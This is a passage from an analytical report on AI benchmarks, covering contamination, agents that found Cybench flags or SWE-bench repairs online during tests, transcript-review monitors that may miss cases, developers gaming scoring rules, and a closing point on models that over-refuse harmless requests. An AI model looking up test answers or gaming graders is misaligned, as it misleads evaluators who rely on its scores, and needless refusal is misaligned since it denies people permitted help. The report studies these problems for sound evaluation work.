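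Comparisons like these are inexact. xAI's Cybench score rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 53% for Grok 4.20, or about four more challenges out of 40, but the standard error is close to 8 points. For the newer model, xAI used a modified version of MASK, a public honesty test. Published figures can also be wrong. The changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrections to the MASK results and several others, made five days after the card first appeared.

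### Whether publication leads to safer releases

Publishing an evaluation makes a release safer only if it leads a developer to run a test it would not otherwise have run, or to run a test better. The test must then reveal a real fault, and the developer must repair it before release in a way that holds up outside the test. Adoption figures cover part of the first step. Abbas and colleagues write about maintaining tests, not about what developers did with the results. Reuel and colleagues scored what companies reported, but did not check whether the models became safer. UK AISI cites Inspect's users and contributors as evidence of its success. None of the three measured whether publication caused safer releases.

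Reuel and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of whether developers reported more after Inspect Evals appeared in November 2024. On bias, which several tests in the library measure, developers' reports scored an average of 0.42 for detail in the last quarter of 2024, 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. With only 11 to 22 models in each quarter, these swings may reflect which companies happened to release models. Concordia found that refusals of harmful chemistry requests had barely improved over a year in which good public tests were available. This is discouraging, but refusals might have got worse without the tests.

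xAI's cards contain more direct evidence, from a single company. Before releasing Grok 4, xAI switched off its safeguards and measured what the model knew about biology and chemistry. The model scored 87% on the biology questions in WMDP, the large public set of proxy questions on hazardous knowledge. On two tests of laboratory troubleshooting it did better than human experts. xAI wrote that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons requests because of the model's strong abilities in those fields. If that account is right, testing led to a safeguard. xAI might have added the filters anyway, and it could have paid for private tests.

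A better study would be hard to run because the material is already free to everyone, so there is no unexposed group to compare with. Researchers could instead offer engineering help to a random half of, say, 60 small developers. An independent tester would then examine every release with questions that none of the companies had seen. If the helped companies released models with fewer faults, that would be good evidence that making tests easier to run improves safety, though it would measure the effect of help rather than of publication. Researchers could also wait for a new public test and see whether the faults it measures decline faster than similar faults it doesn't cover. That would come closer to measuring the effect of publication, but companies may also be working on those faults for other reasons.

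### Objections

Companies can use a good score on a public test as advertising. The interviewee who mentioned "product adoption" more or less admits this, and a company that runs ten tests can publish only the best four. Customers can at least repeat a public test, if the model is available, and see which well-known tests are missing. A company's own private tests offer them less. Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.00 on xAI's internal set of harmful chat requests, but nobody outside the company can repeat that test. The poor 30% result came from AgentHarm, which is public. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests set different kinds of task. The public test is far more useful to outsiders, although repeating it won't reveal whether the company trained its model to pass it.

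The complaint that the most important tests are missing from the public collection is harder to answer. Institutes keep many of their tests for severe harm private, and Abbas and colleagues report that outsiders have no standard way to get results on private sets. A low score on WMDP's proxy questions is mildly reassuring, and a developer whose model scores high should consult a specialist. Yet xAI reported about 90% on all three parts of WMDP for Grok 4.20, and if most capable models score that high, nearly every developer will need a specialist. For Grok 4, xAI relied on outside testers for its claim that the model was worse than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. The bakery company would struggle to arrange outside testing. This may not matter much for its first release, since its most likely problems are hijacked orders and bad advice, which the public tests cover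 reasonably well. Access to private tests would matter more for a developer whose next model is likely to reach the abilities those tests measure.

Running a test also does not commit a developer to any action. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July 2025 that Grok 4 was already out, and xAI's model card for it is dated 20 August. Grok 4.20 was publicly available when xAI published the model's AgentHarm result and wrote that it would continue to explore further safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

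Some developers tie their decisions to test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out the AI developers xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess their models. If a company's policy names a public test and a limit, outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. Without such a commitment, pressure to test has to come from customers or the law. Public tests make a legal duty easier to justify, because a government could hardly require a company of twelve people to test its model if that meant hiring an evaluation team.

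## How published questions and answers contaminate results

Anyone can download the tests in Inspect Evals, including companies that collect web text to train language models, so a model may have been trained on the questions and answers. A model with internet access can also look up a published test while taking it. In either case, the model may get the test's questions right without being able to answer similar ones.

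### Copies in the training data

Suppose the institute posts its 400 bread items and a developer's web crawler collects the page. Someone pastes the sunken-loaf question into a baking forum, where other people argue about the answer. A blogger translates the question into Spanish, and another company uses a language model to write 10,000 similar practice problems. If the institute then took its page down, the crawled copy, the forum thread, the translation and the practice problems would all remain.

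*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes similar routes. Other websites may quote the items, developers may use them to generate synthetic data, and some public datasets mix test questions with training material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds solution fragments, records of discussions and text distilled from other models. A developer that deletes every exact copy may therefore still leave enough related text in the training data to help its model reach the answer.

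Contamination is common even when only exact copies are counted. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of three large text collections for benchmark questions. In one collection, with text up to 2022, the search flagged 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. A single web crawl from January 2025 contained fewer questions from most benchmarks, probably because it was smaller, but newer benchmarks had begun to appear in recent text.

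Estimates of contamination vary with the method. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used another form of text matching on a sample of 513 MMLU questions and estimated that 13.8% were contaminated. The figures for single subjects are much less reliable because the sample averages about nine questions for each of the 57 subjects. The 66.7% for philosophy may mean six questions out of nine.

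Finding a question in a collection of text doesn't prove that any particular model learned it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from tests of four open base models, which have been through the first and largest stage of training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model normally continues in the same format and makes up more questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued with the next questions in the real test, in the right order and with the right answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

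Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. The table gives the share of items they counted as leaked on six of their 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
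| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A complete match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the question before, except on WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by a single word. All four models wrote out 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, but a model given one sentence of a pair can produce the other without having seen it. The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than the matches, because a model may have learned a question and not written it out during the experiment.

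Contamination in a base model also passes to models built on it. The bakery software company started from a free open-weight model, so its model could get an inflated score on GSM8K even if the company never trained it on mathematics questions.

### Answers found during the test

In late 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from its past agent evaluations. It had built a tool that used language models to search them for solutions reached in unintended ways, and people then checked each successful case that CAISI reported.

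Cybench's 40 hacking challenges come from past competitions, in which contestants look for a secret string called a flag. Competitors and organisers often post walkthroughs afterwards. CAISI found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and one case of its predecessor, o3, doing the same. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that appear in flags of that type, and submitted the match. At the time, CAISI's instructions didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs.

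SWE-bench Verified, the set in UK AISI's catalogue of faults from 12 Python projects, has a similar weakness. Programmers have already repaired the faults, so anyone can read the repair in a newer version of the software. CAISI left internet access on so that models could install packages. In 498 tasks, o3 twice found a newer version of the code and used it to solve the problem. CAISI found no such case for the four other models in that comparison.

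Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the review for CAISI, report that this happened in at least 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts and at least 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified. These rates are low, but the only models that found Cybench answers online were among the newest and most capable in the review. Today's models are more capable still, so the 2025 rates may not predict their behaviour well. Even a few cases can matter on Cybench because it has only 40 challenges, so one answer found online adds 2.5 percentage points to the score for a single run.

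Agents can sometimes find an answer without using the internet. CAISI discovered that some had read a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Agents can also gain credit by exploiting flaws in the scoring program, which keeping the questions secret would not prevent.

### From a benchmark to similar questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) sets out NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy, which covers only the items in the test, and generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. A tester can estimate generalized accuracy from a benchmark score as long as the items are a fair sample of those questions. Contamination makes the sample unfair because the model has had a chance to learn the benchmark items but not the others. Adding more items from the same published source, or repeating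 each item more times, would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Let *p* be the model's true accuracy on unseen items, *c* the share of the benchmark's items to which it has been exposed, and *m* its accuracy on those exposed items. Then:

observed score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*

Suppose a model can diagnose half of all failed loaves, so *p* = 50%. It has seen 30% of the published items and gets 90% of those right. Its score is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90%, or 62%. That is correct for the published items but 12 points too high for failed loaves in general.

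The inflation equals *c*(*m* − *p*), so it depends on both the share of items the model has seen and how much seeing an item improves its accuracy. With the same 30% exposure, a strong model that gets 85% of unseen items right and 95% of exposed ones gains only 3 points. Contamination can therefore make a weak model appear to be catching up with a strong one.

The institute could test for inflation by publishing a random 200 of its 400 items and hiding the rest. The model above would be expected to score 62% on the public half and 50% on the hidden half. The standard error of the difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200), or about 4.9 points, which makes the 95% interval roughly 12 ± 10 points. With inflation of 12 points, the institute would find a statistically significant gap in only about two-thirds of repeated trials.

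Moderate contamination would usually go undetected. If the model had seen 15% of the public items, the expected gap would be 6 points, and the institute would detect it less than one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the institute would need about 1,100 items in each half. Finding "no significant difference" with a hidden set of 200 items is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Running each item several times helps somewhat, according to NIST's *New Report* on the statistical guidance, and so can a statistical model that accounts for question difficulty, though it requires extra assumptions.

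Even a clear gap doesn't show how much of the test leaked. A 12-point gap could mean that the model saw 24% of the items and gets all of them right, or that it saw 60% and gets 70% of them right.

The formula also helps judge a correction that Qin and colleagues propose. Their "Anti-Hack" score counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's model loses 1.5 points. But the correction gives a model no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. It leaves a score of (1 − *c*)*p*, which for the bread model is 35%, well below its true accuracy of 50%.

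ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100 to 3.7. Only 3.7% of the problems could still earn credit, and the model solved all of them. By the same calculation, it got about 97% of the unleaked OpenBookQA questions right, compared with 98.6% overall, and about 86% of the unleaked GSM8K questions, compared with 91% overall. It may also have learned many of the remaining questions without writing them out, or these old tests may now be easy for it. The evidence that the questions leaked is strong, but ERNIE fell to last place in large part because leaked questions earned no credit.

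### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping 500 that seemed fair. Developers widely used it to compare models' programming ability. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

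OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the benchmark's marking had failed and its answers were no longer secret. One early sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden checks for one of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later release of the software.

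OpenAI then tested for exposure more widely. It gave GPT-5 the description, official repair and hidden checks for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained. Because GPT-5 had the answers, it could have revealed them in its questions, so a second judge checked for this whenever the first reported strong contamination. OpenAI staff reviewed the examples of strong contamination that the company published.

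All three models reproduced an official repair or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 supplied a repair after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a rule for valid usernames when given only the task's reference number.

OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall, or how many points this had added to their scores. The audit shows exposure in all three models but doesn't measure *c* or the inflation. It does give a reason to think that exposure helped. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and found serious faults in the checks or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. A correct repair may fail such a task because the checks look for a particular name that the description doesn't mention, but a model that remembers the official repair will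 know the name. For these tasks *p* is close to zero and *m* may be high, so a little exposure can have a large effect.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive. Contamination can make competitors look better, especially those with open models, and OpenAI might welcome a reason to dismiss their scores. However, OpenAI's own model was also contaminated, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the *SWE-bench Verified* page, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

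OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, none of which contained a complete repair. But in July 2026, after another audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

### Fresh questions in the old style

A model's recall of an answer shows exposure, but testers need new questions that match the old ones to measure how much its score is inflated. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set designed for the study to match GSM8K's style and complexity. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%, with the Phi and Mistral families among the worst affected. Leading GPT and Claude models of the time barely fell. Either their developers had been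 more careful, or the models could solve the new problems well enough that having seen the old ones made little difference.

Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.32. Zhang and colleagues concluded that memorisation was probably only part of the explanation. A developer may also collect training problems that resemble the benchmark, or choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, without training the model on any test item. Even the most affected models could solve many new problems.

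More recently, *CoEval* (2026) deliberately contaminated a very small open model by training it until it had memorised 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. The small model's 26-point fall is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o mini's 7-point lead on the fresh questions is less certain, because with only 100 questions the margin of error on that lead is about 12 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

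Qin and colleagues also repeated a 2026 test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have adapted too closely to familiar tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder. The second explanation is difficult to rule out without testing programmers or models known never to have seen the originals.

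Rewording the questions takes less work than writing new ones, but the result is harder to interpret. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes get the original question right and a paraphrase wrong, as you would expect if they had memorised the original. But models also often get the original wrong and a paraphrase right. A tester who counted only the first kind of case would mistake ordinary sensitivity to wording for contamination.

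Another check is to remove part of a multiple-choice question, such as one of the options, and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports this check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing part correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed correctly on some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

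A deeper weakness of matched sets is that contamination may raise scores on them too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded benchmark questions. Scores rose on other questions from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic levels of contamination, the reworded questions could raise these scores about as much as exact copies.

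If a developer's training data included paraphrases of the 200 public bread questions, the model's score on the 200 hidden ones might rise too, because the same bakers wrote both sets from the same source and in the same format. The gap between the two scores would shrink, and the institute would wrongly conclude that the model had not been trained on the test material. To detect the contamination, the institute would need questions about the same skill from different bakers, and it would have to keep them from leaking through the company's interface during earlier tests.

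### Detecting exposure in training

Test makers can add a long random code, often called a canary, to every copy of a test, along with a request not to train on the file. Developers can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can check for exposure by measuring whether a model assigns the code a higher probability than random codes of the same length, as a blog post on tianpan.co (2026) explains. According to the post, anyone who wants to train on the test can remove the code first, but most contamination is accidental.

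Accidental copying can also lose the marker, since a baker who pastes the sunken-loaf question into a forum has no reason to include a random code. If a model recognises the code, it was probably trained on a document containing it, though not necessarily on the answers. Failure to recognise the code doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have been trained on every question in some other form. The check also requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many commercial services don't provide.

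Developers can search their training data for benchmark questions. *K2-Horizon* searched for any eight-word sequence shared with a benchmark item, giving rare sequences more weight than common ones and requiring closer matches for short items. It deleted the whole document when the overlap score reached 0.85. It found that contamination was rare and that about two-thirds of the deleted documents came from four datasets. It removed contamination for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, so its data may still contain items from others, and it acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Outsiders usually can't repeat such a search, because few developers publish their training data.

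Some methods need access only to the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes one that uses the order of the questions. A model that was not trained on a test should not assign a higher probability to its published order than to a shuffled one, so a measurable difference is good evidence that the training data included the file. This method would be well suited to ERNIE, which wrote out questions in sequence, but it would miss a model trained on the same questions one at a time from forum posts.

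A simpler defence is to use new questions, because a model cannot have trained on questions that didn't exist when its developer collected the data. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) compared 20 models from ten providers on a test about company reports. The test's makers had kept the questions and answers off the public web until they released it, and the researchers checked for contamination by comparing models with different training cut-off dates. They expect that such a benchmark can become partly contaminated within months.

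The cut-off date is also easy to misread, because a developer may add newer text in later stages of training, and a newly written question may rest on old material, as the Python repairs did. A jump in scores after a benchmark's release does not prove contamination either, since newer models are often better. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing trends across benchmarks to find a rise specific to one of them, though such a rise could still come from legitimate work on the skill that benchmark measures.

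### Preventing lookups during the test

Disconnecting a model from the internet stops it from searching for answers online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI is moving its coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it allows models to install software and visit a list of approved sites, because real security researchers look things up and a disconnected model may appear less capable than it is. CAISI saw models consult documentation and use an online database of factorised numbers, and considered both legitimate. It has also rewritten its instructions to state what models may not look up.

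An offline test can still contain its own answers. SWE-bench Verified tasks come with a record of changes to the software, which may include changes made after the fault was repaired. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had looked at some of these later changes, but found no case of the model reading the official repair. Evaluators can delete the record and any leftover solution files, but disconnecting a model from the internet doesn't remove answers it learned in training.

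Transcript review can sometimes catch both kinds of contamination. OpenAI first noticed the problem with "edit_only" by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning. In a more systematic check, Qin and colleagues looked for cases where models stated grading rules that neither the task nor their earlier work had revealed. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this on 9 of 63 programming and computing tasks, and its predecessor did it on 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the figures were 34 and 6 out of 66. In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges from the hidden checks.

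These counts are less certain than they look. An automatic judge produced them, and a model might state the usual ranges of choral voices without having seen the test, because they are in any harmony textbook. A model can also use a remembered answer without mentioning its source, so the transcript looks like ordinary good work.

Another difficulty is that agents can produce far more text than people can read. CAISI's tool combines the verdicts of several reviewer models. CAISI staff began with loose criteria that flagged too much, such as any internet search, and refined them by checking the results by hand. CAISI still warns in its review that the tool may have missed cases.

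CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when they had the intended solutions, because they could then detect when a model had reached the answer another way. Test makers can help by distributing machine-readable solutions, but those files would also be ideal training data. CAISI suggests that test makers consider sharing the files only on request.

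## Training to a known test, and tests that become too easy

A developer can raise its model's score without seeing any of the questions if it knows the test's subject, the answer format and how answers are scored. An institute may publish all three while keeping every question private. Training for the test in this way may produce the improvement the institute wanted, or it may raise only the score. As models become more capable in general, even a secret test can become too easy to be useful.

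### A higher score with no leaked items

Suppose the institute keeps its 400 bread items private but publishes its scoring rule. A reply passes if it names both causes of the fault and gives a workable check, and there is no penalty for also naming wrong causes. A company's model normally names two causes and a check, and passes 50 of the 100 final items.

The company reads the rule and trains the model to list eight common causes every time. The right two now appear in the list for 85 loaves, so the score rises from 50% to 85%. But when a baker asks which two of the eight to fix, the model is still correct for only 50 loaves. Keeping the test items private did not prevent this. Nobody at the company has seen one, but a long list earns credit on any item that the institute marks this way.

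The institute could deduct marks for wrong causes, or have a baker judge whether the advice would help. Using a baker is slower, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate marking can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily.

A similar weakness exists on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by asking users to vote between two anonymous replies. Users write their own questions, so nobody can learn them in advance. But the formula that turns votes into rankings is public and fixed, and Truong and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to optimise for the site's voting rather than general quality.

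Practice with a test's format can also have a large effect. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into the first stage of training. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

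The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, the gap between those models and the other older ones was much like the original gap.

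Some of the newer models' lead could have come from memorised questions, so the researchers looked at two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Testers usually score these by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability, without listing the options together. Scored that way, the newer models had no clear lead. When the researchers listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models did much better than the older ones on the same questions. The newer models had probably become better at multiple choice, whether or not they had seen the questions.

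These models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not call this cheating, and a company that sells a chatbot has good reason to train it on questions and answers. But anyone comparing two models may mistake extra practice for greater ability.

A developer can also learn about a test through its scores, even if the institute never releases an item. It can submit several versions of a model, keep the one that does best, change it slightly and submit again, finding out which changes raise the score. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as one way information about a test reaches a model.

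### Reporting the best results

Developers can improve their published results without training to a test, by reporting only their best scores. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.

Suppose a company enters 27 models in the bread test, each with a true accuracy of 70%. Each model gets a fresh draw of 100 items, so the standard error is about 4.6 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, or 79%. If the company announces only that score, readers will think the model is 9 points better than it is. This can happen even if every score is measured correctly and the items are kept secret.

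Choosing which tests to report has the same effect. If two equally good models take ten unrelated tests, and each is equally likely to win any one test, a given model has an 83% chance of winning at least four. Its company can then publish four wins and leave out the other results.

A held-out test doesn't prevent either kind of selection. Readers would need to know how many models the company entered and which tests it ran. The institute can publish both without revealing any test items.

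### The evaluator moves first

Economists model this kind of situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. Here the evaluator announces how it will test, and the developers decide how to prepare. The evaluator does best by predicting their likely response before choosing its rules.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) applies this to public rankings. Each model in its game has an underlying ability that developers know but the evaluator does not. A developer can pay for training that raises its model's score only on this benchmark, and its reward depends on the model's rank. Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would want to change its own if the others kept theirs.

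For example, suppose first place is worth £1 million and each extra point costs £100,000. Without special training, company A would score 72 and company B 70. B can take first place for a little over £200,000, so A spends enough to retake the lead, and B responds by spending more. B will not spend more than £1 million, which would raise its score to 80, so A can secure first place by spending a little over £800,000. B then gives up. Once B stops training, A no longer needs to train to win, so it stops too. B can then take first place cheaply, and the contest starts again.

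In their remedy, "tune-before-test", the evaluator gives every model the same training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it, so further training has much less effect. If each extra point in the example now costs £1 million and A is still two points ahead, B would have to spend over £2 million to win £1 million, so neither company trains and the better model still ranks first. In a case study, Chen and colleagues applied 3,000 steps of shared training and estimated that a developer would then need at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

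This method needs no secrecy, which makes it a serious alternative to hiding a test. But the evaluator must be able to train the models, and companies with closed models may not allow that. The method is also a poor fit for safety tests, because if an institute trains every model to refuse harmful requests before testing it, the scores apply to models that nobody will release.

### Randomness and hidden weights

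*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers a case closer to an entrance exam than a ranking. A judge sees one feature of each applicant, such as an SAT score, and decides whom to accept. Applicants can pay to improve the feature, but this never makes them better qualified.

In the paper's simplest example, half the applicants are qualified and have a high score, and half are unqualified and have a low one. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 by faking a high score. If the judge accepts everyone with a high score, all the unqualified applicants fake one, and the judge is wrong about half the applicants. The judge is also wrong about half of them if it accepts everyone or nobody.

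Now suppose the judge promises to accept every high scorer and half the low scorers, chosen at random. Faking raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only equals its cost, so nobody fakes. The judge is right about all the qualified applicants and half the unqualified ones, or 75% of all applicants.

This works only if the judge keeps the promise. Once all the applicants have submitted scores without faking them, the judge could accept only the high scorers and be right every time. Applicants who expect that will fake their scores. Braverman and Garg prove that in their setting, any random rule more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. An institute that announced random marking would face the same temptation, and many developers would object to a mark that depended on chance.

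Truong and colleagues see a parallel with a held-out test whose items change, since the same model may get a different score each time. The parallel is limited. In Braverman and Garg's example, the applicants know the exact odds, and randomness works because it makes faking less profitable. A fresh draw of bread items makes scores vary, but a model that lists eight causes will still do better on almost any draw. Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as impractical because some information is bound to leak.

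Hiding how much each part of a test counts is closer to what an institute might do. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. They also describe how some law schools have gamed the published formula that the magazine *U.S. News* uses to rank them, by cutting their full-time intake to raise its median test score or by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

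In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer publishes the weight given to each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easy one. The employer can instead announce two possible sets of weights and choose between them at random.

The bread test can show the effect if the institute scores two skills, diagnosing a failed loaf and preventing the next failure. A company has ten weeks for training, and each week adds either 4 points to the diagnosis score or 3 to the prevention score. The hidden weights are equally likely to be 90% for diagnosis and 10% for prevention, or the reverse.

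| Company's choice | Gain with published 50/50 weights | Gain if diagnosis has 90% | Gain if prevention has 90% | Average gain with hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks on diagnosis | 20 | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| Five weeks on each | 17.5 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 |

The company spends all its time on diagnosis if the weights are published. If they are hidden, diagnosis still gains more points on average, but it might gain only 4. A cautious company will give up 2.5 points on average to avoid that risk.

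The argument depends on how cautious the company is. A company that cares only about the average will behave as it did before. If the institute sets a pass mark that requires a gain of 15 points, balanced training always passes and specialised training passes half the time, so hidden weights give the company good reason to choose balanced training. If only first place matters and winning requires a gain of 30 points, only specialised training can win, so hidden weights give it no such reason.

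Ederer and colleagues prove that published weights are better than hidden ones if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier or isn't cautious enough, or if the employer has little need for effort on both tasks. Hidden weights are better in some other settings, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task. They consider only simple payment rules for the employer, so they don't show that hidden weights are better than every possible published scheme.

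### Tests that leave things out

These models assume that the evaluator knows everything it wants to measure. An AI institute doesn't, and developers may know about abilities or dangers that it has not thought of. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proves that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot give a developer any reason to work on abilities outside it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) points out that a common benchmark can also steer competing developers' investment towards the same capabilities.

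Private tasks chosen at random can work better than published ones. Suppose the institute forgot to include gluten-free bread in its test. If it publishes the test, the company can see the gap and ignore the subject. If the test is private, the company may guess that gluten-free loaves will come up and train for them. The benefit depends on what the company expects. If it expects only questions on white sandwich loaves, it will train for those, and keeping the test private will achieve nothing.

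The benefit also wears off as developers see more of the test. *Strategic Evaluation* gives an upper limit on what the public can lose when a developer trains for the expected test rather than for everything that matters:

loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + *N*)

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, *k* the number of tasks revealed in each test, *t* the number of tests so far, and *N* the number of tasks that matter. The limit assumes that the developer knows all those tasks and starts with an accurate idea of their importance.

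With 1,000 tasks and scores out of 100, a test that reveals 50 tasks limits the loss to 19 points after one round. By the seventh round, the limit exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. If each test reveals only 10 tasks, the guarantee lasts for 33 rounds. But smaller tests are less precise. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 4 points with 50 tasks and 9.5 with 10. Truong and colleagues' *Strategic Evaluation* recommends that evaluators keep adding tasks based on outside evidence of what their tests have missed, because new questions on the same subjects would not fill those gaps.

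Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. Truong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghalme and others in which hiding the rule had this effect, particularly when the judge didn't know what applicants believed the rule was. An institute that keeps its test secret could have the same problem if an honest developer guessed wrongly what the test measures and spent months fixing the wrong fault.

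They also cite research by Bechavod and others on applicants who pool what they know about a hidden rule, which gives groups with different information different chances to improve. Large AI companies with many models to submit, and staff who used to work for competitors, can probably work out more about a held-out test than the twelve-person bakery software company can. Hiding the rules could therefore widen the advantage that large companies already have.

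### When training for the test is improvement

Much preparation improves an applicant, although Braverman and Garg assume that none does. The bakery software company trained its assistant for AgentDojo by teaching it to ignore instructions in invoice footers, which also made the assistant safer to use. If a test covers all the behaviour people want, in proportion to its importance, a developer can raise the score only by improving the model. In that case, the institute should publish as much as it can so that developers know what to work on.

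A test of refusals looks like a good candidate, because people do want models to refuse harmful requests. Several things can still go wrong.

A model's score on harmful requests may not show whether it refuses too much. A model that rejects every question containing the word "poison" will do well on these requests, but it will also refuse to help a baker who has found rat poison near the flour. Testers can check for this with harmless prompts, provided the developer has to do well on both sets.

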